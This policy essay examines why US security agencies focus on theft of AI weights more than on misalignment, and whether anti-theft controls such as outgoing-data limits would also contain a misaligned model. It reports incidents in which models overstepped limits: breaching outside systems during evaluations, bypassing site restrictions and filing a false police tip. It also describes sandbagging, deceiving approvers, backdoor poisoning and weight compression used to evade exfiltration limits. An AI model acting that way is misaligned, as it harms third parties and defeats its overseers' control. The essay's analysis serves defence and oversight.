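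If the allegation about weights is true, it is the most important fact in the debate, but it is impossible to check because Harris and Harris do not name the insiders, the models or the states. They support the general concern with several public cases, including a Chinese hacking group's attempts to trick OpenAI staff with fraudulent emails, Ding's theft, and a stolen Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. None of these was a theft of model weights. "Almost certainly" appears to be a judgement about what China could do and would want to do, rather than a report of an observed theft, though the judgement may well be sound.

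Aschenbrenner had argued for security to preserve a lead in the race. Harris and Harris wrote more bluntly that there is no lead to lose until the laboratories are secure, because China may learn about a company's advances before the American government does. In their view, a laboratory that pushes ahead as fast as possible is mainly helping China.

They also addressed misalignment, listing "loss of control" as one of the main challenges alongside supply chains, laboratory security and oversight. They accepted that controlling a superintelligence may be impossible. They wrote that a national project should assess the best available control techniques and take the results into account when deciding which capabilities to develop and when, but that this must be balanced against "an imperative for speed", given how much China was investing. Their summary did not qualify laboratory security in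 this way. They presented it as something the project needs from the start, even though it would be expensive and disruptive. They thus used rivalry with China to justify both more security and less patience about control.

### Washington takes up the cause

Members of Congress had complained for years about theft of secrets from other industries, and they extended the complaint to AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at a House Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2025, Republican Darrell Issa attributed China's speed in AI partly to intellectual property theft and evasion of export controls. The following month, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting the most sensitive AI systems from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large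 developers to publish a document explaining both how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight.

Warnings about China became more frequent in the spring of 2026. On 16 April Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, gave the House committee on competition with China testimony titled *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). That month the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and three security agencies repeated the charge in their September advisory.

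New models also made the danger easier to picture. The administration's approach changed as officials confronted systems such as Anthropic's Mythos that can rapidly find weaknesses across computer networks, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Aschenbrenner had to ask readers in 2024 to imagine a future model worth stealing, but by 2026 officials could point to an existing one that a foreign service might use against American hospitals or water companies soon after copying it.

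Two presidential documents followed in June. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about attackers, helping to vet staff, staging joint test attacks, strengthening data centres, and funding research that companies can't undertake alone. RAND and its allies had been asking for much of this, but the partnerships are voluntary and the memorandum sets no standard equivalent to SL5.

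The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability", the ability to monitor and correct a system. This is recognisably alignment work. But while the instruction on theft covers the companies' best models, wherever they are, the one on control covers technology that agencies need for their own missions. It therefore does not cover a model that a laboratory has not sold to the government.

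The hearings continued through the summer. In June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House China committee that Beijing had built an extensive system for acquiring American commercial and technological secrets (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). On 21 July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

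The fullest version of this case comes from David Feith, in congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He called for a "new counterintelligence map for the AI age". He argued that during the Cold War, most of the technology worth stealing was in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly compact defence industry, and the agencies that catch spies organised around those places. Now much of it is in private AI laboratories, chip factories and commercial data centres. China's intelligence services have every reason to follow it there, he said, so the American agencies should too. The argument doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence or alignment, which probably helps explain its appeal to officials who have no settled view on either.

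The "AI Force" that Trump announced in September 2026 had a different origin. Several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, and *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes the new body as Trump's answer to them. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the government would watch over the industry and also look out for "BAD".

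On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the same body under a new name. He had by then ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The force's task, in the statement quoted by ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is to coordinate federal efforts so that America continues to lead the world. Guarding laboratories might become part of that task, but the statement does not mention theft, so the force is better evidence that the administration wants to race its rivals than that it fears their spies.

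### What thieves are known to have taken

Despite all this activity, few thefts have been publicly documented. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none of the cases made public since then is a confirmed theft of weights.

Two cases became public in October 2026. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device would pick up plans and methods rather than weights.

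The other was an intrusion at Anthropic. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The intruders were not spies, but a small firm got that far in half a day, and a hostile intelligence service would have had no reason to disclose the same intrusion.

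The absence of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that model weights are safe, because few major state operations ever become public. Chinese firms opened thousands of disguised accounts to collect Claude's answers, which they would have had much less reason to do if they already had its weights. This is slight, indirect evidence that those firms did not have the weights, but an intelligence service could still have a secret copy.

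The concern therefore rests mostly on what states can do and have reason to want, and much less on what they have been caught doing at AI laboratories. This is a reasonable basis for policy, because a government that waited for proof of a stolen AGI would act too late. But people who worry about misalignment have long been told that their fears are speculative, and by the summer of 2026 their concern was better documented than state theft. On 16 July, five days before the House Intelligence Committee met to discuss spies, Hugging Face announced a cyberattack that OpenAI later traced to its own models.

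## Why do security agencies grasp espionage more readily than misalignment?

Security agencies have heard of misalignment. CNAS quotes a definition from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which describes alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. Agencies find it harder to give the problem to an office, fund the work and decide what would count as progress, all of which they had done for espionage long before anyone trained a language model.

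### Does familiarity follow the evidence?

The public record on AI models contains more evidence of misbehaviour than of espionage, so it doesn't explain why security agencies grasp espionage more readily. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights, whereas two developers and a government institute described repeated misbehaviour by models between July and October 2026.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. In September the company added a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests models, published its own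 case on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

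On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one belonging to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic attributes most of the October behaviours to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

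Counting incidents is an unfair way to compare the two dangers, because a developer can search its own records for misbehaviour, while a competent thief tries to leave no trace. The harm from misbehaviour has also been small so far. The cases for worrying about misalignment and theft both rest mostly on prediction. Officials accept the prediction about theft more easily, and the public record on AI models can't explain why. Classified evidence may be part of the reason, as may decades of state espionage in other fields.

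Misalignment is also hard to recognise, even with the full record. In July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the internet, while the instructions told the models that they were offline. Six weeks later Anthropic had changed its mind, after its researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident with stronger hints that the outside systems were real. The model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, though they found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic builds these models and employs alignment researchers, yet its first assessment was too lenient. An agency that saw only the intrusion would have even less reason to suspect misalignment.

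### An enemy to respond to

A spy works for somebody, and RAND came close to testing how much this matters in a series of crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president during a massive cyberattack. RAND ran the scenario four times, in two-hour sessions designed for ten to 16 people. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and had no known motives.

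The players favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They believed the United States had not worked out how to find, track and shut down the compromised systems, or built the means to do it. Many also noted that most people with the necessary expertise worked for private companies.

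This makes sense, because much of what a security council can do is aimed at someone with something to lose. A president can threaten Beijing or negotiate with it, but has nothing to offer a program whose motives nobody knows. Still, the exercise doesn't prove that the players were helpless because they had no enemy to confront. The agents in the scenario had already spread very widely, and a state attack on that scale would also be hard to stop. The players also said they would need a response plan whoever was to blame.

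Governments manage many dangers that have no enemy behind them, such as air crashes and harmful medicines. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI resembled standard practice in the aviation and pharmaceutical industries. The lack of an enemy therefore helps explain why security agencies, whose job is to counter enemies, would neglect misalignment, but it can't explain why a whole government would.

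### Mandates and language

An agency's mission also seems to affect how it talks about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 documents and public statements from US government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "control", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

Some researchers distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based language names an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no clear opponent, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. Theft by China fits easily into threat-based language, while misalignment fits better into risk-based language because it can arise from ordinary training.

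The sharpest contrast among the 25 texts studied is between Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. The commission's report mentions China 696 times. "Militarization" makes up 10.67% of the codes applied to the report and "regulation" 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in Biden's order. Across all 25 texts, "adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

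Twenty-five texts is a small sample, and this comparison uses only two of them. An executive order gives agencies instructions, so it would probably contain more about regulation than a commission's report on national competition, whoever wrote them. The two texts are also four years apart and come from different administrations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, and that they could not determine how much of the difference was due to politics and how much to mandate. They finished collecting documents in 2024, before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. How often a theme appears is also better evidence of what an institution wants to emphasise than of what its staff understand.

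Agencies' mandates explain a good deal that the lack of an enemy in misalignment doesn't. When the White House ordered agencies in June 2026 to help companies guard their models, it could give the job to officials whose staff already catch spies and defend networks. No security agency had a comparable staff for misalignment. Extending a mission to a new target is much easier than creating one, because the budget, careers and congressional committees already exist.

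MI5, the British domestic security service, is a partial exception. It has pursued spies for more than a century, but its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, also raised "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. The Independent reported that British spies had begun work on the problem. McCallum described it as a potential future risk, separate from "today's threats", and introduced it by recalling MI5's record against "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". A counterespionage service can evidently take up misalignment, though McCallum did so by treating the model as a new kind of adversary.

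### Suspects, clearances and files

Agencies have legal powers to investigate suspected spies, withdraw their security clearances, prosecute them or impose sanctions. After the false murder tip in Philadelphia, there was no suspect, and the police issued a statement telling technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information.

For a model, the rough equivalent of a background check is a check of its training. CNAS recommends cryptographic techniques that would let outsiders verify a developer's claims about training data and methods while protecting its trade secrets. But a clean record would not settle whether a model can be trusted, though it might for a job applicant. In the game experiment with the coin, the agent learned the wrong goal even though nobody had done anything wrong in training.

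Legal powers probably explain little of the difference, because they have not worked especially well against theft. The judge in Linwei Ding's case threw out the espionage counts, and American courts cannot reach a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. Officials kept worrying about Chinese espionage anyway. The law gives them a way to respond to a threat they already recognise.

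Officials can also identify what a thief would steal more easily than they can identify misalignment. They can ask a company where its weights are, how many copies exist and who can open them. Any misalignment is in those same weights, but nobody can locate it there. Engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its rules, but they can't do that with weights.

Yet officials also worry about algorithmic secrets, which hundreds of people may know and could reveal in a phone call. So an agency can take a threat seriously even when there is no single object to lock away. Having one does make it easier to write recommendations. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of weights and algorithmic techniques, even though its subject is AI that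 escapes human control. It also calls for "robust safety cultures", which would be much harder to inspect.

### Precedents that mislead

People who work in security know stories about stolen secrets, many of them from the atomic bomb project. Soldiers also know stories about machines that failed, and CNAS begins with these. In 1991, a software timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people on their own side. Such accidents led to decades of spending on testing, which CNAS considers reasonably effective for conventional software.

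These precedents can make misalignment seem more familiar than it is. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but it can make a misaligned system worse. A misaligned system may also pass its tests. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to them like a successful grasp. A misaligned system is also more likely than an unreliable one to keep working towards the wrong objective and to resist correction. An official who thinks of misalignment as a reliability problem will ask for more of the usual tests and a more capable model.

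The other well-known precedents for misalignment are films. McCallum assured his audience that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", a disclaimer the head of a security service would hardly need in a speech about Russian spies.

### How would an agency know it was winning?

Success against spies is hard to measure, because a company that has lost nothing looks the same as one that hasn't noticed a theft. But RAND's security levels give companies and officials a target, and an inspector can check whether two people really have to approve an operation on the weights.

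Developers have often described misalignment risk only in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025 and put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". That may have been a sound judgement, but an official can't tell from it how much to spend, or whether a rating of "very low" next year would mean the risk had fallen.

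Test results are hard to interpret because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model was more prone to misbehave. A lower rate of misbehaviour may therefore mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at recognising tests, an ambiguity that doesn't arise when testing locks. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed.

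*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to give officials a scale they would recognise. Its mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but fall below the economic threshold that US homeland security and intelligence bodies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The Philadelphia tip would presumably count as a deviation. The scale could help an agency decide how seriously to take an incident, but it can't show whether a model already in service is misaligned.

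Speed is much easier to measure than the risk of misalignment. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, in which the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". A commander can report adoption rates every month, but has no comparable figure for the risks of "imperfect alignment" that the strategy accepts.

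### Explaining misalignment to a defence audience

CNAS's *Off Target*, published in March 2026, puts misalignment in terms familiar to defence officials by presenting it as an obstacle to using AI. It argues that until recently models were not capable enough for the most sensitive work, but that as they improve, the question will be whether anyone can trust them with more data, links to command systems or the open internet. On this view, the country that can rely on its systems will have the advantage, which makes alignment part of the Pentagon's existing mission.

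CNAS also argues that misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations unlike those in training, and a hidden fault is more likely to appear in them. Developers also commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military or intelligence user needs a model that will keep information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and assist in the discriminate use of force, without carrying those habits into other work.

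The paper's main recommendation is that agencies treat alignment separately from reliability when they buy, test and deploy models. They would need specialists, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the US government, would add alignment to its work. CNAS wants test environments that realistically imitate national security systems, like the practice ranges that cyber defenders use. It also proposes exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model with access to email and code, and looks for ways to do harm undetected. Government research agencies would fund alignment work that companies neglect. Agencies with sensitive uses would consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one model doesn't affect everything and one model can check another.

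Applying normal procurement practices to misalignment could make it worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive, which a monitor can catch. CNAS warns that if agencies penalise models for such passages, developers may train the models to stop writing them without removing the deception.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a reason to think this appeal to national interest could work. Losing control of advanced AI would harm individual states as well as humanity, so a government could act to prevent it out of self-interest. They compare this with biological weapons: states first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty.

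*Off Target* is weaker evidence that defence officials have taken up the subject themselves. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the paper, and its staff were urging people to go into AI security as early as 2019. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, did comment on it. Many of the paper's recommendations are also limited to models that agencies buy or use, as is the instruction on controlling AI in the White House memorandum of June 2026.

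CNAS tied its advice to duties that Congress had already created. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. Because the law already requires these steps, only a framework that tests for misalignment separately from unreliability would suggest that an agency had listened to CNAS. The White House memorandum's instruction on control matches one of CNAS's recommendations in *Off Target*. But the administration's AI plan had called for investment in AI control and interpretability in July 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, so the memorandum is poor evidence that any agency acted on it.

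## Does protecting the weights also contain a misaligned model?

A security agency could help contain misaligned models without understanding misalignment, if the barriers it recommends against spies also stop a model from getting out. There is a good case that they do. Whether a thief steals the weights or the model sends them out itself, the copy ends up beyond the developer's safeguards and control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats exfiltration as a single outcome that either a rogue employee or a rogue model could cause.

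Developers and regulators have grouped the two dangers together for years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, gave two examples of the risks its containment measures were meant to address, a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction if stolen and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". As Delaney and colleagues point out, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

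### The model as an insider

A spy has to get into the company, but a model used internally is already there, often with access to the code, the training systems, the safety tests and sometimes the security controls. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest assessing both models and employees by their means, motive and opportunity. Where a company might interview an employee about debts, it can test a model with a "honeypot", which gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and see what it does.

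Defences against states and against misaligned models overlap most in limiting opportunity. If two people have to approve any operation on the weights, a bribed engineer can't copy them alone, and neither can a model that has got hold of one engineer's login. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues place experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, so code written by a model doesn't run beside the weights. They regard a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, and write that the defences against it "substantially overlap" with those against states.

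Protecting the weights doesn't automatically contain a misaligned model, though. The first draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Its building requirements also depend on which threats a company is worried about, so one that plans mainly for theft of weights and encryption keys could end up with a different building from one that also plans for sabotage and "autonomy threats".

Human approval can also fail if the model deceives or persuades the people who give it. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) describes a model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. A model might also persuade someone to carry a hard drive out of the building.

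### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights is the clearest control that works against both thieves and escaping models. Weights are far larger than written answers, so a company can allow enough traffic to serve its customers and still make copying the model very slow. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. Its security systems can detect and block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over many of its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights unnoticed. The physical cap in the SL5 draft doesn't depend on detection.

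*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The same limit applies to a model trying to copy itself out, because it has to send just as many bytes over the same connection.

Suppose the weight file is 1,000 GB and the limit is 10 GB a day. Copying the file takes 100 days if the thief can use the whole allowance, and 1,000 days if customers' answers take up nine-tenths of it. Time matters because each day is another chance to get caught. If the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is 0.99 to the power *T*, which is about 37 per cent for 100 days and 90 per cent for ten.

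The theft would take ten days if the thief first compressed the file to a tenth of its size. Engineers normally compress a model so that it runs cheaply straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little lasting loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days.

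The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. A model with 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards, lost only 1.6 percentage points on a general knowledge test after it was compressed roughly sixteenfold and repaired. A model with 7 billion weights lost more, though it got much less repair. For larger models, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but did not fully test what the models could still do. Their scenario also assumes that the intruder already has unencrypted weights, and it leaves out the computing needed to compress them on the victim's servers, which a defender might notice. So a company shouldn't base its limit on the full size of the file, but the study doesn't show that stealing a frontier model is easy.

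Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. The first, training a model to resist compression, made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second rearranged the weights at intervals so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together, but an attacker could undo at least some of the rearrangement. The most promising was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It added almost no overhead and survived further training, though nobody had yet tried to remove it on purpose.

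A watermark helps only after the weights have left the developer's control, though it might deter a government that fears exposure from stealing them. There is less reason to think it would deter a model from escaping, although it could help investigators recognise an escaped copy.

Defenders can use compression too. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 proposal from Redwood Research aimed at both misalignment and misuse, suggests placing a weaker model on each side of the barrier. The strong model would then send out only the information needed to correct the weak model's guess. Redwood Research thought this might reduce the traffic a hundredfold, but was very unsure. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer.

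All this works much better for text than for video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who receives half an hour of video a day, along with speech, images and text, gets about 38,000 times as much data as one who receives only text. A company that sells video would need a far looser limit, unless it kept the weights on separate machines from those that produce the video.

Redwood Research estimated about a 25 per cent chance that limits on outgoing data could cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights without physically entering the data centre, and about a 60 per cent chance that serious effort on limits and compression would be a useful line of defence. These were guesses by an author who said they weren't a security expert. The main uncertainty was how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with its own size, which outsiders can't check. The SL5 draft depends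 on the same ratio, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a company will need other controls if its models aren't much larger than the output that has to leave.

Some refinements would work better against an escaping model than against a state. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests. A model could not then send out its weights without repeated requests from someone outside, but a spy service could make those requests by posing as a customer.

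The limit also does not stop attacks that involve no copying. Redwood Research notes that an intruder could leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the company's own computers. This would probably be much less harmful than a full theft, but could still cause huge problems. A misaligned model might also be able to run itself secretly on those computers. It already has chips, data and access there, so it may have little reason to leave.

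### Five dangers and one set of controls

Nobody has measured how the common security controls perform against all the ways a model can cause harm, so the ratings in this table are judgements about how much each control should help, given how it works.

| Control | Theft by a state | Self-exfiltration | Sabotage by an outsider | Harm within authorised access | Flaws passed to a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
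| Physical limit on outgoing data | Much | Much | Little | Little | Little |
| Network with no internet connection | Much | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Two-person approval for operations on the weights | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Only tested, signed programs near the weights | Some | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Chips that shield data during processing | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |
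| Staff vetting | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Screening of data from outside | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Signed records of training data and model versions | Little | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Monitoring and blocking of a model's actions | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some |

The controls that are most effective against theft are also the most effective against self-exfiltration, which supports the hopeful view. But the trouble so far has come from other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut wrote that AI systems had already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and broken into other people's systems, but that full escape and infiltration by an AI insider were still hypothetical.

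When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they did not need to take their weights with them. The commands for a cyberattack are tiny compared with a weight file, so a limit on outgoing data would have made little difference. A test environment with no route to the internet, which security engineers already recommend against spies, would have helped a great deal. Isolation can therefore protect outsiders from a misaligned model, but it can't protect the company's own work, because the model has to do that work inside the barrier.

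Confidentiality controls keep out those without permission, but a model that writes a company's software has permission to read and change the code. It could use that access to plant a weakness in the code or skew an experiment without leaking any secrets. Nor does a model need to leak secrets or exceed its permissions to "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test to hide an ability. Human reviewers could catch some of this, but Delaney and colleagues expect automated research to move so fast that it could strain people's capacity to oversee it.

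Training the next model may be the most worrying work to entrust to a misaligned one. AI developers already use models to produce training examples and to grade other models' answers. A misaligned model could tamper with either, or with the training code, and the faults could build up over several generations. Small changes might be enough. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The same number was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

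A limit measured in gigabytes would not stop 250 documents, and they would never need to leave the company anyway. Screening may also miss them, because the SL5 draft requires checks on data that enters from outside, while examples written by the company's own model originate inside. The same security measures would then protect the flawed successor just as they would protect a sound one.

Banerjee and Aarne thought that models then probably lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to tamper with a successor in this way. They expected later models to acquire all three. They also expected those models to have ample opportunity, because many companies want AI to take over AI research, including alignment research.

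### Corrupting a model without stealing it

An attacker can harm a rival's AI without copying it. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping it free of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne argue that governments and companies have given AI integrity too little attention, and that nobody has produced anything like RAND's security levels for it.

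An attacker might make a model worse at its job, but the developer would probably notice in ordinary performance tests. Subversion, Banerjee and Aarne's term for making the model itself serve the attacker, is harder to detect. A crude version gives the model a political slant, which testers can find by asking it about politics. A backdoor can stay dormant throughout testing because it needs a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a "secret loyalty", where a model secretly schemes for the attacker in every situation, without a trigger. They did not think current models were capable of this.

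Some of these attacks need no access to the company. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. As a result, users could get past the model's safeguards. The researcher worked alone, and all large developers collect training data from the open internet, as DeepSeek did. Attackers can't be sure their text will survive filtering, though. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used late in training is more reliable but usually takes an insider.

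Security against theft is poorly suited to stopping this. A company can tightly restrict outgoing data because it needs to send out so little, but training requires vast amounts of incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues propose quarantining external data until software and people have checked it, though today's checks are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. A state that finds the weights too well guarded to steal might therefore try to corrupt the model instead. It would gain less than from a copy it could use itself, and corrupting an American model would not help a government that wants its own frontier model. But sabotage would appeal to a state that mainly wanted to slow its rival down or spy on the rival's customers.

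Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences against such attacks: protecting computer systems, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and "AI control". Only the first is ordinary security work, and alignment researchers already work on the last two. Examining the model means testing its behaviour and looking for malicious patterns in its weights. AI control means assuming that a model may be compromised and watching for harmful actions so as to block them.

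This is a better argument than the one about locks that security and alignment work complement each other, because it gives an official who cares only about foreign sabotage a reason to fund alignment tools. Banerjee and Aarne ask the US government's advanced research agencies to fund work on detecting subversion and on AI control. The overlap is limited here too, because signed records can't reveal a fault that arose during normal training.

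### A well-aligned model is worth more to a thief

Theft may become more dangerous if alignment research succeeds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that methods for making AI do what people want also make it more useful to people with terrible aims. The argument concerns AGI that far surpasses humans at every kind of intellectual work.

An aspiring dictator could do little with a powerful system that pursued its own goals, because the system would not reliably carry out a plan with many steps. Alignment makes the system predictable and lets people steer it. If the weights are then stolen, the thieves are "effectively in the position of AI designers" and can use the same alignment methods to turn the system to their own ends. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" similarly acknowledges that its method, in which a model gives the feedback that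 trains another, makes it easier to train harmful systems as well as good ones.

One reply is that developers could align AI with everybody's interests, so that it couldn't be turned against any group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this works in principle. In practice, thieves can retrain the model, so it matters little whose interests the developer aligned it with.

A more promising reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could resist misuse by itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably mostly succeed. But many alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and change its goals. A corrigible model might accept a thief's corrections as readily as its developer's. A model that refused the thief's corrections might also refuse its developer's, which is one of the main things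 people fear from a misaligned AI.

How much the trade-off matters for theft depends on what the thief could do without the developer's help. The best-known alignment methods are public, and any state able to steal a frontier model presumably has engineers who can apply them. The developer's alignment work saves such a thief some time and money. It would matter much more if alignment required a difficult method that only one company had. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the question "necessarily speculative", and they examined only a few techniques.

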